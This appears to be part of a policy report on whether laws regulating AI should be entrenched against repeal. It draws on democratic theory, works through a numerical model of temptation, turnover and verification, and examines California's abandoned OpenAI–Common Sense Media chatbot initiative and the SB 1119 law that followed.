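Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, traced a difficulty in Waldron's own position to three beliefs. Waldron holds that nobody has authority over other people unless it can be justified to each of them, leaving aside crazy or vicious objections. He also holds that reasonable people disagree about almost everything, including fairness and legitimacy, and that majority decisions have authority. But if reasonable people can object to every account of legitimacy, they can also object to majority rule, and then no government has any authority.

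As a way out, Waldron suggested that a state may enforce a law against people who reasonably reject it, even though they have no duty to obey. Estlund answered that a state allowed to do this could enforce the best laws without ever needing a vote. He thinks Waldron should instead admit that some sincere objections to majority rule are unreasonable. Waldron could then no longer dismiss an entrenched right merely because decent people object to it. Estlund adds that this would not by itself justify a powerful court, since people may reasonably doubt that a court would apply the right standard better than a legislature.

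Estlund also asks why fairness should favor majorities. Tossing a coin is equally fair to everyone, yet nobody wants to make laws that way. Waldron answered that voting gives each person a greater chance of deciding the outcome than picking one person's opinion at random. In an assembly of nine, for example, if the other eight members are equally likely to vote either way, each member casts the deciding vote about 27 percent of the time, while a lottery would choose each member's opinion 11 percent of the time. But Estlund sees no reason in fairness to prefer the higher chance, and because that chance shrinks as an assembly grows, the argument would favor tiny legislatures. People must value majority rule for some reason besides fairness, and an obvious possible reason is that it tends to produce better decisions.

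### Kis's wider model

Kis bases his defense of precommitment on the quality of decisions. He accepts that a people differs from Ulysses in both ways Waldron describes, but points out that the same objections would apply equally to parliaments. Representatives are a tiny fraction of the citizens, may disagree with most of them, and follow their own judgment instead of instructions. Rousseau concluded that a people that lets representatives make its laws has enslaved itself. Waldron does not want to accept that conclusion, so he needs to explain how people can hand over decisions and still govern themselves.

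Kis keeps only the basic structure of the Ulysses story and replaces two of its parts. He replaces the contrast between a clear mind and a clouded one with a difference in how often procedures lead to good decisions. This "epistemic asymmetry" can exist even if everybody is rational. He also requires some means of control after the fact instead of exact instructions. The people who choose the better procedure need not know in advance which mistakes it will prevent.

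His main example is the choice between a parliament and direct popular votes. The French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to pick the correct one, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time with 101 voters and almost always with 1,001. This seems to favor letting everybody vote on everything.

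Kis replies that each person's chance of being right does not stay fixed. One vote among millions hardly ever matters, so voters rationally spend little time informing themselves, and on complicated issues they may err in the same direction. If their chance of being right falls to 45 percent, the theorem then implies that a larger electorate is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Representatives, by contrast, have staff, working time and a realistic prospect of affecting the result.

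Self-government requires more than better decisions. Citizens must also control those who decide for them. Kis imagines a voting machine that sometimes swaps the yes and no votes at random. It treats everybody equally, but citizens would rightly feel insulted, because they vote to steer the outcome. Citizens control representatives by voting them out. Legislatures control judges by amending the constitution, or by revising a law that a court has struck down and, if necessary, defending it in court again. Kis thinks amendment should be quite difficult, but a broad and lasting coalition should always be able to achieve it.

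He needs courts because elections can lead politicians to give way to voters they know are mistaken. Even a conscientious party may decide that giving way is less harmful than losing to a worse party. If a minority loses its rights as a result, its members have a serious complaint. Judges do not have to win elections, and a single person can bring a case before them.

Kis's model answers much of Waldron's objection, because the earlier majority no longer gets its authority from having come first or been calmer. For Kis, a decision is authentically the community's own to the extent that the community treats all its members as equals, and a later majority can meet that standard as well as an earlier one. But people who disagree about rights may also disagree about which procedure is better. Kis replies that they can compare procedures without agreeing on any particular decision, by looking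 at who has the time, the information and the right incentives. That reply is persuasive about an uninformed electorate of millions but less so about courts and parliaments, and Kis himself says the comparison needs testing across many countries over long periods.

The model gives only limited support to entrenched AI policy, because Kis defends rules about who decides and judicial protection for citizens' equal standing. He thinks occasional policy mistakes need not be of moral concern "unless the aggregate loss" is very great. People who fear a catastrophe from AI could reasonably invoke that exception, but his reasoning would then support a better way of making decisions about dangerous systems, perhaps an agency with technical staff whose rulings the legislature can overturn.

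### Rights that depend on how people adopt them

Waldron also argues that a constitutional right is not democratic just because it was adopted democratically. If the people voted for a dictatorship, democratic principles might be a reason to let them have it, "but it would not follow that dictatorship is democratic". González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, replies that this argument holds for some constitutional rights but not others.

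He is defending writers who set a high standard for what counts as a democratic origin. Dworkin cited a 1986 poll in which 71 percent of British people thought a bill of rights would improve their democracy, but he wanted that support to survive intense public debate before anyone acted on it. The American constitutional theorist Bruce Ackerman distinguishes ordinary politics, with its apathy and bargaining, from rare periods when citizens argue at length and reach a wide consensus. In his view, a right adopted in such a period has better democratic credentials than the statute it blocks.

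González-Ricoy separates political rights, such as voting and free assembly, from non-political ones, such as privacy or environmental rights. Political rights make up the form of government, so their content determines whether they are democratic. Belgium's electoral law is democratic because of features such as proportional representation. He uses postwar Japan's electoral law to show that a democratic law can have an undemocratic origin. A right to privacy has no such connection with any form of government, and in his view whether it is democratic depends mainly on whether people adopted it by democratic means. He sets aside a disputed group of rights, including public schooling and freedom from arbitrary arrest, that some theorists regard as preconditions of democracy.

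By this reasoning, a clause that lets only humans vote would be judged by its content, while whether a limit on AI training is democratic would depend on how people adopted it. A limit adopted after a long national debate would have a stronger claim to being democratic than one that a narrow majority rushed through before an election.

This defense takes for granted that a people can precommit itself as a person can, which Waldron and Elster deny. A good debate in 2030 also cannot include the voters of 2060. González Ricoy's doctoral dissertation, *Constitutionalism, the Workplace, and the Scope of Democracy*, was harsher about precommitment theories. It concluded that they do not deal adequately with disagreement and that they return to an old picture of society as a single body with one set of interests.

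### Commitments that nobody chose

Rothwell rejects the assumption that a real commitment must be self-imposed, which she calls the "agent-dependent condition". Because of it, critics insist that the living never chose their constitution, and defenders look for some roundabout sense in which they did. In her view, nature commits people to some things, since an infant without care will die. Law and custom commit them to others, through categories such as "citizen" or "defendant" that no individual created. People exercise choice afterwards, when they complete a commitment, break it or undo it. Someone who has resolved to become a lawyer breaks that commitment by leaving law school, but has undone it if she no longer wants to be one.

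Rothwell concludes that a constitution can commit people who had no say in it. She concedes that this is undemocratic, but says that being undemocratic is a constitution's purpose. She also answers Elster's worry that constitutions may not bind at all. A document cannot physically stop anyone, she argues, but it makes some otherwise routine acts serious, and other people treat them that way.

Rothwell is right that people can have obligations they did not choose. Countries inherit debts and treaties, and few people think a new majority may ignore them. Waldron can accept this. He objects that the people who did the binding present it as the later majority's own self-government, and Rothwell herself gives up that claim. Her argument therefore leaves open whether one group had a good enough reason to bind another.

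The reasons she does give concern survival. People cannot live without a society, and a society falls apart if too many of its members leave, revolt or die. Constitutions protect certain things because they matter to survival, and those things would matter just as much if no constitution mentioned them. If an AI system could end human control, a society would have to deal with the danger whether or not it had passed a law. But people who want to survive can disagree in good faith about which systems are dangerous and what to do about them, so the shared need to survive does not justify entrenching one group's answer.

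### Five questions for judging a case

None of these authors offers a test for particular laws. The five questions below are this report's own, based on their arguments. A law that does badly on these questions can still be worth having, but its supporters must then justify it as a restraint on other people, which is harder than justifying self-restraint.

1. **Does the binder give up its own power or someone else's?** This is Seip's suspicion turned into a question. It helps to ask who would feel the constraint in the first few years. A government that expects to stay in office gives up something real, whereas one that is about to lose gives up its successor's power.

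2. **Is the target a lapse that the bound would themselves regret?** Ulysses would regret swimming to the Sirens, but Bridget might never regret reopening her library. Supporters of a rule should be able to describe the lapse in advance, and to say how an observer could tell it apart from an honest change of mind.

3. **Did opponents consent or have a real say?** Ackerman's long debate and wide consensus set a demanding standard, and a bare majority that votes in a hurry falls well short of it. Later generations cannot take part in the original decision, so for them the question is whether they have a realistic chance to revise it.

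4. **Does the rule keep later choice open or settle a disputed matter?** A rule that lets people vote or replace their rulers gives a later majority something it needs, as Holmes argued. A rule that fixes a contested policy decides for that majority what it might have wanted to decide itself. Some rules do both, by closing off one option so as to keep many others available.

5. **Can the rule be released when facts change, and who decides?** A release condition that a technical body can check by shared methods is closer to a rope than one that turns on a word such as "safe". If judges or officials have to interpret the condition, it matters whether a later majority can overrule them, and how large a majority that takes. A decision-maker who benefits from the restriction has a reason never to find that the condition has been met.

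## Temptation, turnover and new knowledge: a worked model

Suppose a legislature adopts an AI safety rule and votes a year later to repeal it. No one can tell why from the vote count alone. The members may have lost their nerve when the rule became burdensome, an election may have replaced them with people who have other aims, or the original members may have learned that the rule was less useful than it had seemed. Only the loss of nerve resembles Ulysses's temptation by the Sirens. An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the three cases.

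### Three reasons to repeal the same rule

In year 0 a legislature considers a rule that would make AI developers test their models and fix the faults they find. The rule would cost the country 6 in year 1, in money and delayed products, and prevent harm worth 10 in year 2.

This legislature counts everything after the current year at half weight. In year 0 both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the rule is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, and it passes. In year 1 the cost is due and counts in full, while the benefit still counts at half. The rule is now worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the legislature repeals it, although nobody has learned anything new. In year 2, when the harm arrives, the same legislature will wish it had kept the rule.

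Economists call this time inconsistency, which means preferring one course in advance and another when the moment comes, with no new information. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), which opens with Ulysses's orders to his crew, traced it to the way people discount the future. The reversal requires special treatment of the present, not just impatience. Someone who discounts at a constant rate will carry out his plans, because the relative importance of two dates stays the same as they approach. For example, a legislature that halved the value of each further year would put the rule at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.25 × 10 = −0.5 in year 0 and at −1 in year 1, so it would oppose the rule in both years and never pass it.

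Suppose an election brings in a new majority before the vote in year 1. The new majority gives year 2 full weight but thinks preventing the harm is worth only 4. It values the rule at −6 + 4 = −2, so it repeals the rule, does not regret the repeal in year 2, and would also have voted against the rule in year 0. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a real case of turnover. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government, and President Trump rescinded the order after taking office.

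The majority in year 0 values the rule at 2 and loses that value under either repeal. It therefore has the same reason to bind a weak-willed successor as one that disagrees with it. To call this self-binding, it needs evidence about which kind of successor it will face.

That evidence can be hard to get, because turnover can produce something that looks like temptation. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model a party that values public money more while it is in office and can decide how to spend it. The party prefers to leave costly measures to later years, when its opponents may be in charge. The more often power changes hands, and the further apart the parties are, the less weight the government gives to the future. Harstad and Kessler use this to explain why governments sign environmental treaties that will bind their successors.

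Differences in patience within a single assembly can have the same effect. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) proves that if a group's members discount the future at all differently, every efficient way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent, unless it makes one member a dictator. Suppose half the legislators count all years equally and the other half care only about the current year. In year 0 the rule is worth 4 to the patient half and 0 to the rest, which averages 2. In year 1 it is worth 4 and −6, which averages −1. These averages are the same as the tempted legislature's, though no member has had a lapse of will, so what looks like weakness may be an unnoticed disagreement.

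### Inconsistency without impatience

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) identified a kind of time inconsistency that requires neither impatience nor disagreement. Suppose a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would protect any that were built. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for dams. It has chosen the best policy available at each date, given an aim that everyone shares. The bad result comes from what people expect the government to do later. Kydland and Prescott say it is "not due to myopia".

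They do not discuss AI, but developers could behave like the house builders. Developers who expect the legislature to waive a testing rule for companies that are not ready have little reason to get ready, and by year 1 enforcing the rule may be too expensive. A law that is hard to change could help by changing what companies do before the vote. The half-weight model leaves this effect out, since the rule costs 6 whatever developers expect. The effect on developers is a better argument for credible deadlines than weakness of will, because it does not depend on later legislators being foolish.

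### Commitment against flexibility

So far the benefit has been known in advance. Suppose instead that it will be 10 with probability p and 2 otherwise, and that the legislature learns which before it votes in year 1. From year 0, all the values below are multiplied by one half, so that factor can be left out.

- If the legislature binds itself, the rule stays whatever happens. It yields 10 − 6 = 4 with probability p and 2 − 6 = −4 otherwise, so its expected value is 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4.
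- If the tempted legislature stays free, it repeals the rule in either case, because keeping it is worth −1 when the benefit is high and −6 + 0.5 × 2 = −5 when it is low. The result is 0.
- If the rule applies only when someone verifies that the benefit is high, it yields 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, which comes to 4p.

At p = 0.7, a binding rule is worth 1.6. The tempted legislature gets 0 without one, so it gains by binding itself, even though it will be stuck with a bad rule three times in ten. A legislature with no bias would keep the rule when the benefit was high and repeal it when it was low. That yields 2.8 without binding, so binding would leave it 1.2 worse off.

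Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study the same trade-off for a person who is tempted to overspend but will also learn things about his needs that nobody else can verify. Without temptation, he would do best to keep all his options. If someone else could verify his needs, a contract could depend on them and he would lose nothing by committing. When he is tempted and nobody else can verify his needs, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, and under a condition on how his needs vary, it requires nothing else. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum. Amador and colleagues apply the result to constitutions, where a cap on public spending can restrain a government that likes spending more than its citizens do. By analogy, a legislature worried about temptation might entrench a low floor of AI safety duties and leave everything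 above it to ordinary law.

Another option, which needs no verifier, is to let the legislature repeal the rule only through an inquiry and a second vote, whose combined burden on it is slightly more than 1. The tempted legislature loses 1 by keeping a good rule and 5 by keeping a bad one, so it keeps the good rule and repeals the bad one. At p = 0.7 this arrangement is worth almost 2.5. Economists call this kind of deliberate waste money-burning. Amador and colleagues had concluded that the best arrangement never needs money-burning when there are only two possible states, but Ambrus and Egorov (2013) showed in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* that it can.

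| Arrangement (p = 0.7) | Tempted successor | Successor with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Free to repeal | 0 | 2.8 |
| Bound to keep the rule | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Rule applies only if verified | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Repeal at a cost just above 1 | almost 2.5 | almost 2.5 |

Moderate obstacles to repeal work well here only because the temptation is also moderate. A legislature that gave later years a weight of 0.1 would lose 5 by keeping even a good rule. Only an obstacle greater than 5 would stop it from repealing, and the arrangement would then be worth less than 1.3, so binding would be better. In the turnover case, the new majority loses 2 by keeping the rule, so an obstacle of just over 1 would not stop it from repealing. With these numbers, the obstacle therefore prevents a lapse but not a real change of aims, though other numbers would separate the two less clearly.

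A majority that binds its successors rarely knows whether they will be tempted. If the rule has a 70 percent chance of being good (p = 0.7), binding them is better than leaving them free only if the chance of temptation is above about 43 percent. At p = 0.9 the threshold drops to 11 percent, because a rule that is very likely to be good is unlikely to do damage when nobody can repeal it. Supporters of entrenchment therefore need to be confident either that the rule is right or that their successors will be tempted.

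### Errors, capture and irreversible harm

The verified rule performs best partly because the model assumes that checking is free and always accurate. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) find that when checking costs money but is cheap enough, the best rule sets a limit and lets the decision-maker exceed it only after an audit. Many countries' budget rules already contain escape clauses of roughly this form. In the numbers above, verification is worth paying for if it costs less than 1.2, the amount that binding wastes.

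Halac and Yared assume that an audit always reveals the truth, but tests of AI systems can be wrong. If the verifier is right only 90 percent of the time, whether the benefit is high or low, the value of the verified rule drops from 2.8 to 2.4. At 70 percent accuracy it drops to 1.6, the same as binding, because someone who always declared the benefit high would also be right 70 percent of the time. Below 70 percent, the verifier does more harm than good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that accuracy will be hard to achieve, since evidence about new risks often emerges slowly and developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves.

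A verifier may also be able to measure the benefit accurately but not be independent. If the industry controls it and it always finds the benefit low, the rule never applies and the result is 0, as if the tempted legislature had stayed free. If the rule's supporters control it and it always finds the benefit high, the result is 1.6, as if the legislature were bound. In both cases, the rule still looks like an impartial test. A tempted legislature can achieve much the same effect as capture by cutting the verifier's budget.

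The model also treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, because repealing a good rule and keeping a bad one each lose 4. That is wrong if the harm is irreversible and very large. If the rule would prevent harm worth 50 instead of 10 when the risk is real, binding is worthwhile when the probability of a real risk is above about 8 percent. But a half-weight legislature that knew the risk was real would keep this rule anyway, since −6 + 0.5 × 50 = 19. A large harm is therefore not enough to justify binding. The legislature is tempted again if the harm is still uncertain when it votes. With a one-in-five chance of harm worth 50, the rule's expected benefit is again 10, and the legislature repeals it. This version is more realistic for AI, and reasonable people will disagree about the probability.

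### What might tempt a legislature

A legislature that regulates AI faces obvious pressure from industry lobbying, international rivalry and the desire for economic growth. Kolt (2024) argues that the leading AI developers are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Such companies have good reason to lobby against a safety rule, particularly when they must start paying to comply, while most of the people it would protect in year 2 do not know that they are the ones who would benefit. Rivalry can create pressure faster, because a foreign company's announcement can make a rule that seemed prudent a few months earlier look like conceding the lead. Growth matters because voters notice lost investment before an election but not the accidents that a rule prevented.

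A repeal under any of these pressures is not necessarily a lapse. If foreign developers who are not bound by the rule can train the same systems, legislators may have learned that the rule prevents harm worth 2, not 10. Lobbyists sometimes bring accurate information about costs, and a majority that puts growth first may simply have different priorities.

Postponement is a better clue. In year 1 the tempted legislature rejects a rule that costs 6 now, but it values the same rule starting a year later at 2, just as it did in year 0. It will therefore tend to postpone the rule instead of abolishing it, and to do so again the following year. Strotz called this the "mañana effect". The new majority in the turnover case has no reason to prefer postponement to abolition, because the rule is worth −2 to it whenever it starts. A legislature waiting for information might also postpone, but it should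 be able to say what it expects to learn and stop postponing once it has learned it. The European Union's delay of its duties for high-risk AI is therefore a useful test of the model.

### The case for waiting

The legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, think the main danger is early legislation, because lawmakers write rules while they know little, and those rules stay in force after more is known. Their example is the computing threshold, which California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both used to identify the largest models. They say that many more models than the drafters intended have crossed the thresholds or soon will, and that computing power may be a poor guide to harm.

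In the model, an unbiased legislature that adopts the rule early gets the full 2.8 if it remains free to repeal it, and 1.6 if it is bound. An ordinary statute would therefore be a small problem if the next legislature could easily correct it, but Dickinson and Frazier argue that ordinary statutes are "sticky". Companies reorganize around them, people who make a living from compliance defend them, and inertia also keeps them in place. A large market can also spread its mistakes. California's flammability standard for furniture effectively became the national standard, and people learned only later that the flame retardants it encouraged did harm to health. If Dickinson and Frazier are right, even a statute with no special protection yields a result closer to 1.6 than to 2.8, and adding a supermajority requirement would make it worse.

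They also think legislators are tempted to legislate, because voters reward visible action and see restraint as negligence. The model can represent this by reversing the signs. A law that brings 6 in political credit now and does 10 in harm to the country next year looks bad a year in advance, at 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, and attractive on the day, at 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1. Someone who expects this kind of lapse has as much reason to bind a legislature against regulating as others have to bind it against repealing. Precommitment theory supports neither side until someone shows which lapse is more likely.

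If legislators do act, Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, required reviews, and "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until, for instance, an agency has the expertise to enforce it. These suit a legislature that expects to learn, but a sunset clause is bad for one that expects to be tempted, because the renewal vote may come just as the law becomes burdensome. A sunset clause also leaves the level of danger at expiry uncertain, because it fixes only the date. A release condition instead fixes the required level of safety and leaves the date open. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) says that each rule for pacing AI fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain in this way.

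Dickinson and Frazier's preferred alternative is the common law, under which courts apply old standards such as negligence to new cases. It adapts well and brings facts to light, but it has some of the drawbacks they attribute to statutes. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Courts also mostly act after somebody has been hurt, which is little use if the harm cannot be undone or is too large for any company to pay for. Dickinson and Frazier do allow narrow, temporary statutes for new risks that affect whole systems.

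The main reply is that waiting can also do harm. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, warn that governments that start building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Suppose an unbiased legislature waits to learn the benefit and adopts the rule only if the benefit is high, but some of the harm the rule would prevent happens in the meantime. At p = 0.7, waiting is worse than adopting even an unrepealable rule early if the delay loses more than about 17 percent of the benefit.

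Environmental economists know this problem well. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) describes two opposed kinds of irreversibility. A regulation's costs can't be recovered once people have paid them, and the damage that an earlier regulation would have avoided can't be undone. On climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favor early action. AI seems closer to the second case, if the *International AI Safety Report* is right that evidence emerges slowly while the technology changes quickly. Dickinson and Frazier would probably dispute that judgment about speed.

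Society can also wait by slowing the technology instead of delaying the law. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when people learn about the risks over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add that people learn both by using a technology and by letting time pass. Use is risky because a technology may be impossible to withdraw, and delay postpones the gains. They recommend that the regulator cap how far developers can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. That is some evidence for learning by use, though a record without disasters is weaker evidence about a harm that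 would happen only once.

In their model, the cap gives the best guaranteed result however companies learn, and it is the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator can carry out without committing in advance. The regulator would never do better by abandoning it later. This seems to remove the need for entrenchment only because their regulator weighs harms and benefits the same way throughout. A half-weight legislature with the same cap would want to raise it as soon as keeping it became burdensome.

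## California's proposed ballot measure on children and AI chatbots

California voters can pass a law by initiative that the legislature may not freely amend, but the legislature cannot restrict its successors in the same way. In January 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, proposed an initiative on children and AI chatbots. The sponsors later halted the campaign, and the legislature passed an ordinary statute instead. The abandoned text still matters here because its amendment clause would have made the law harder to strengthen as well as harder to weaken, and one of its two sponsors was a company it would have regulated.

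### From a veto to an ordinary law

The dispute began with AB 1064, a 2025 bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Common Sense Media sponsored. It covered companion chatbots, programs that can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. The bill would have barred companies from offering children any that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit exchanges. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. Newsom wrote in his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He signed a narrower bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243,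 which requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, the group's chief executive, James Steyer, blamed industry pressure for the veto.

About a week later Common Sense proposed a ballot initiative that reused much of the vetoed bill and went further. It would have sorted AI products for children into four levels of risk, required safety audits, and let children who suffered harm sue for damages, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. In December OpenAI filed a competing initiative that largely repeated SB 243. Each measure provided that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, so a mild measure could have cancelled a strict one even if voters approved both. CalMatters reported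 that critics called OpenAI's move manipulative.

On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls, and pay for independent audits reported to the state's attorney general. It would also have banned advertising targeted at children. Common Sense gave up two earlier demands, a ban on smartphones in schools and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

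Other child safety and consumer groups objected to both the measure's text and the way the sponsors had negotiated it. In a letter to committee chairs, which Common Cause (2026) published, they warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections. By the time the Assembly committee considered the subject in July, the sponsors had put the initiative on hold.

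By then the committee was working on SB 1119, a bill by Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and others that built on the initiative's framework. The June version was stricter than the initiative in several ways. It limited a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the setting. It counted severe psychological harm as well as physical harm and allowed penalties of up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the Assembly amended the bill on 17 and 28 August and passed it on 31 August. A parallel bill went to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026).

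Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors, requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and exposes companies to legal liability if they fail to act. The next legislature can amend or repeal the law by a simple majority.

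### Statute or constitutional amendment

News reports disagreed about what kind of law the sponsors had proposed. KQED and CalMatters described a state constitutional amendment, which CalMatters said needed 874,641 signatures. An amendment would have required another popular vote for every later change to its text, however large the majority in the legislature supporting it.

The filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would amend the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary state law. The official title, in the Attorney General of California's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), includes the words "initiative statute". The measure therefore needed 546,651 signatures, or 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor.

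Padilla assumed that the measure would amend the constitution when he said that it "would create an unnecessarily high-bar to revise and update that law". It would have created a statute instead, but his objection still holds in a weaker form because the statute itself restricted later amendments.

### What the lock allowed

Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* explains that California voters must approve any change the legislature makes to an initiative, unless the initiative waives the requirement. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) waived it in part by allowing the legislature to amend the law with "a two-thirds vote of the members of each house" and the governor's signature, provided that the amendments were "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure".

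California has 40 senators and 80 Assembly members, so an amendment would have needed 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. An ordinary bill needs 21 and 41. Fourteen senators or 27 Assembly members could have blocked an amendment that everyone else supported. Because the threshold was based on total membership rather than votes cast, not voting would have had the same effect as voting no, and a legislator could have helped defeat a child safety amendment without going on record against it.

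The clause's two conditions have different effects. The purpose condition prevents the legislature from weakening the measure on its own. Even if all 120 members wanted to abolish the audits, they would still have to ask the voters. California's courts enforce such conditions. In 1988 voters passed Proposition 103, an insurance law with a similar two-thirds clause, and the legislature later exempted one branch of the industry, surety insurance, from some of its main provisions. The state supreme court struck down the exemption in *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995) because it did not further the initiative's purposes.

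The two-thirds condition therefore mainly affects amendments that further the law's purposes. This is an odd way to protect children from a legislature that might give in to industry, because legislators could not weaken the law even with a two-thirds vote but needed one, rather than a simple majority, to strengthen it.

A two-thirds requirement is partly defensible because it hinders a legislature from presenting a loophole as a clarification. In *Amwest* the court said it would uphold an amendment if, on any reasonable reading, the amendment furthered the initiative's purposes, and a legislature could exploit that deference. But the requirement also makes genuine corrections harder.

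The measure's purposes were also mixed. Its opening section called for protecting children, but it also praised "encouraging new innovations", described the approach as "balanced", and said that California needed "standards that can keep pace with today's technology". A company could have challenged a stricter amendment as upsetting that balance, and a legislature could have defended a looser one as support for innovation. Courts would probably have given the list of specific protections more weight than this general language, but nobody could be sure.

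The same restrictions on amendment would have covered the limits on enforcement. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct. The text barred claims under California's unfair competition law for breaches of those duties. It left children and parents free to sue individually for actual harm under other state laws, but did not extend that assurance to class actions. It also defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury, which left out psychological harm. A later legislature that wanted to let families sue directly for breaches of the new duties would have needed two thirds of both chambers. It might also have had to persuade a court that private lawsuits furthered the purposes of the measure, which listed enforcement by the attorney general among its aims.

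California courts let the legislature pass separate laws on related matters that an initiative neither authorizes nor prohibits, so the lock might not have stopped Padilla's proposed four-year moratorium on toys containing companion chatbots. It would still have applied to a bill that rewrote the measure's audit rules or definition of harm.

### Would two thirds have blocked stronger rules?

John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, one of the groups behind the critical letter. He argued in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that the two-thirds rule would keep lawmakers from responding to new dangers as the technology changed. "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two," he said. In LAist's summary of his view, stronger regulation would become "difficult, if not impossible".

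Common Sense, one of the sponsors, replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or the legislature passed it, but did not directly address the critics' concerns. The reply does not answer Bennett's point, because a law can be the strongest in the country when it passes and still be out of date two years later. OpenAI, also a sponsor, did not comment in time for the story.

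"Impossible" is too strong, however. The Senate passed SB 1119 in May by 39 votes to none, and an amendment would have needed only 27. The Assembly had passed an early version of AB 1064 by 59 to 12, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), despite industry opposition. That was only five votes more than the two thirds an amendment would need. Nine members did not vote. If six supporters had also not voted, the bill would still have passed comfortably as ordinary legislation but would have failed as an amendment to the initiative.

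So the two-thirds rule would have mattered most for amendments that a clear majority supported but the industry fought hard. Technical corrections and responses to a well-publicized tragedy might have reached two-thirds easily. A governor's veto, not a lack of votes, stopped AB 1064, and the measure's amendment clause kept the governor's role.

Later events lend some support to Bennett's worry about speed. The Assembly was still rewriting SB 1119 three days before it passed the bill. An initiative's sponsors have to settle the wording before they collect signatures, and after that voters can only accept or reject it. When Common Sense filed its first initiative, MultiState warned that language drafted in 2025 would not become law until 2027. A two-thirds clause adds to that problem by making it harder for lawmakers to correct a text that was already old when it took effect.

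### A lock with a regulated company behind it

Common Sense's original initiative would have let a simple majority of the legislature amend it with the governor's signature, while OpenAI's required two thirds, Ballotpedia (2025) reported. The merged measure, formally an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, kept the two-thirds threshold, so the advocates gave up an easier route to stronger rules. This does not prove that OpenAI insisted on the threshold. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the merged text, and two-thirds clauses are common in California initiatives.

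In one respect OpenAI was binding itself, because it would have accepted duties that the attorney general could enforce and that the company could not drop when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's scaling policy never had such an outside enforcer, and the company revised it on its own authority. Rules that apply to every chatbot company also ease the competitive pressure that made Anthropic retreat.

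The sacrifice looks smaller given what OpenAI was already doing. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company, it announced that parents could link their accounts to their children's, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. The Assembly committee's analysis lists these steps. Much of the measure would have required OpenAI to continue them and its competitors to match them.

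In return, the company would have gained protection against rules it liked less. Bennett suspected that this was its motive. Others speculated that OpenAI feared a ban on young users like those that other countries have imposed for social media. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, instead told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with parents and lawmakers, and that trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate".

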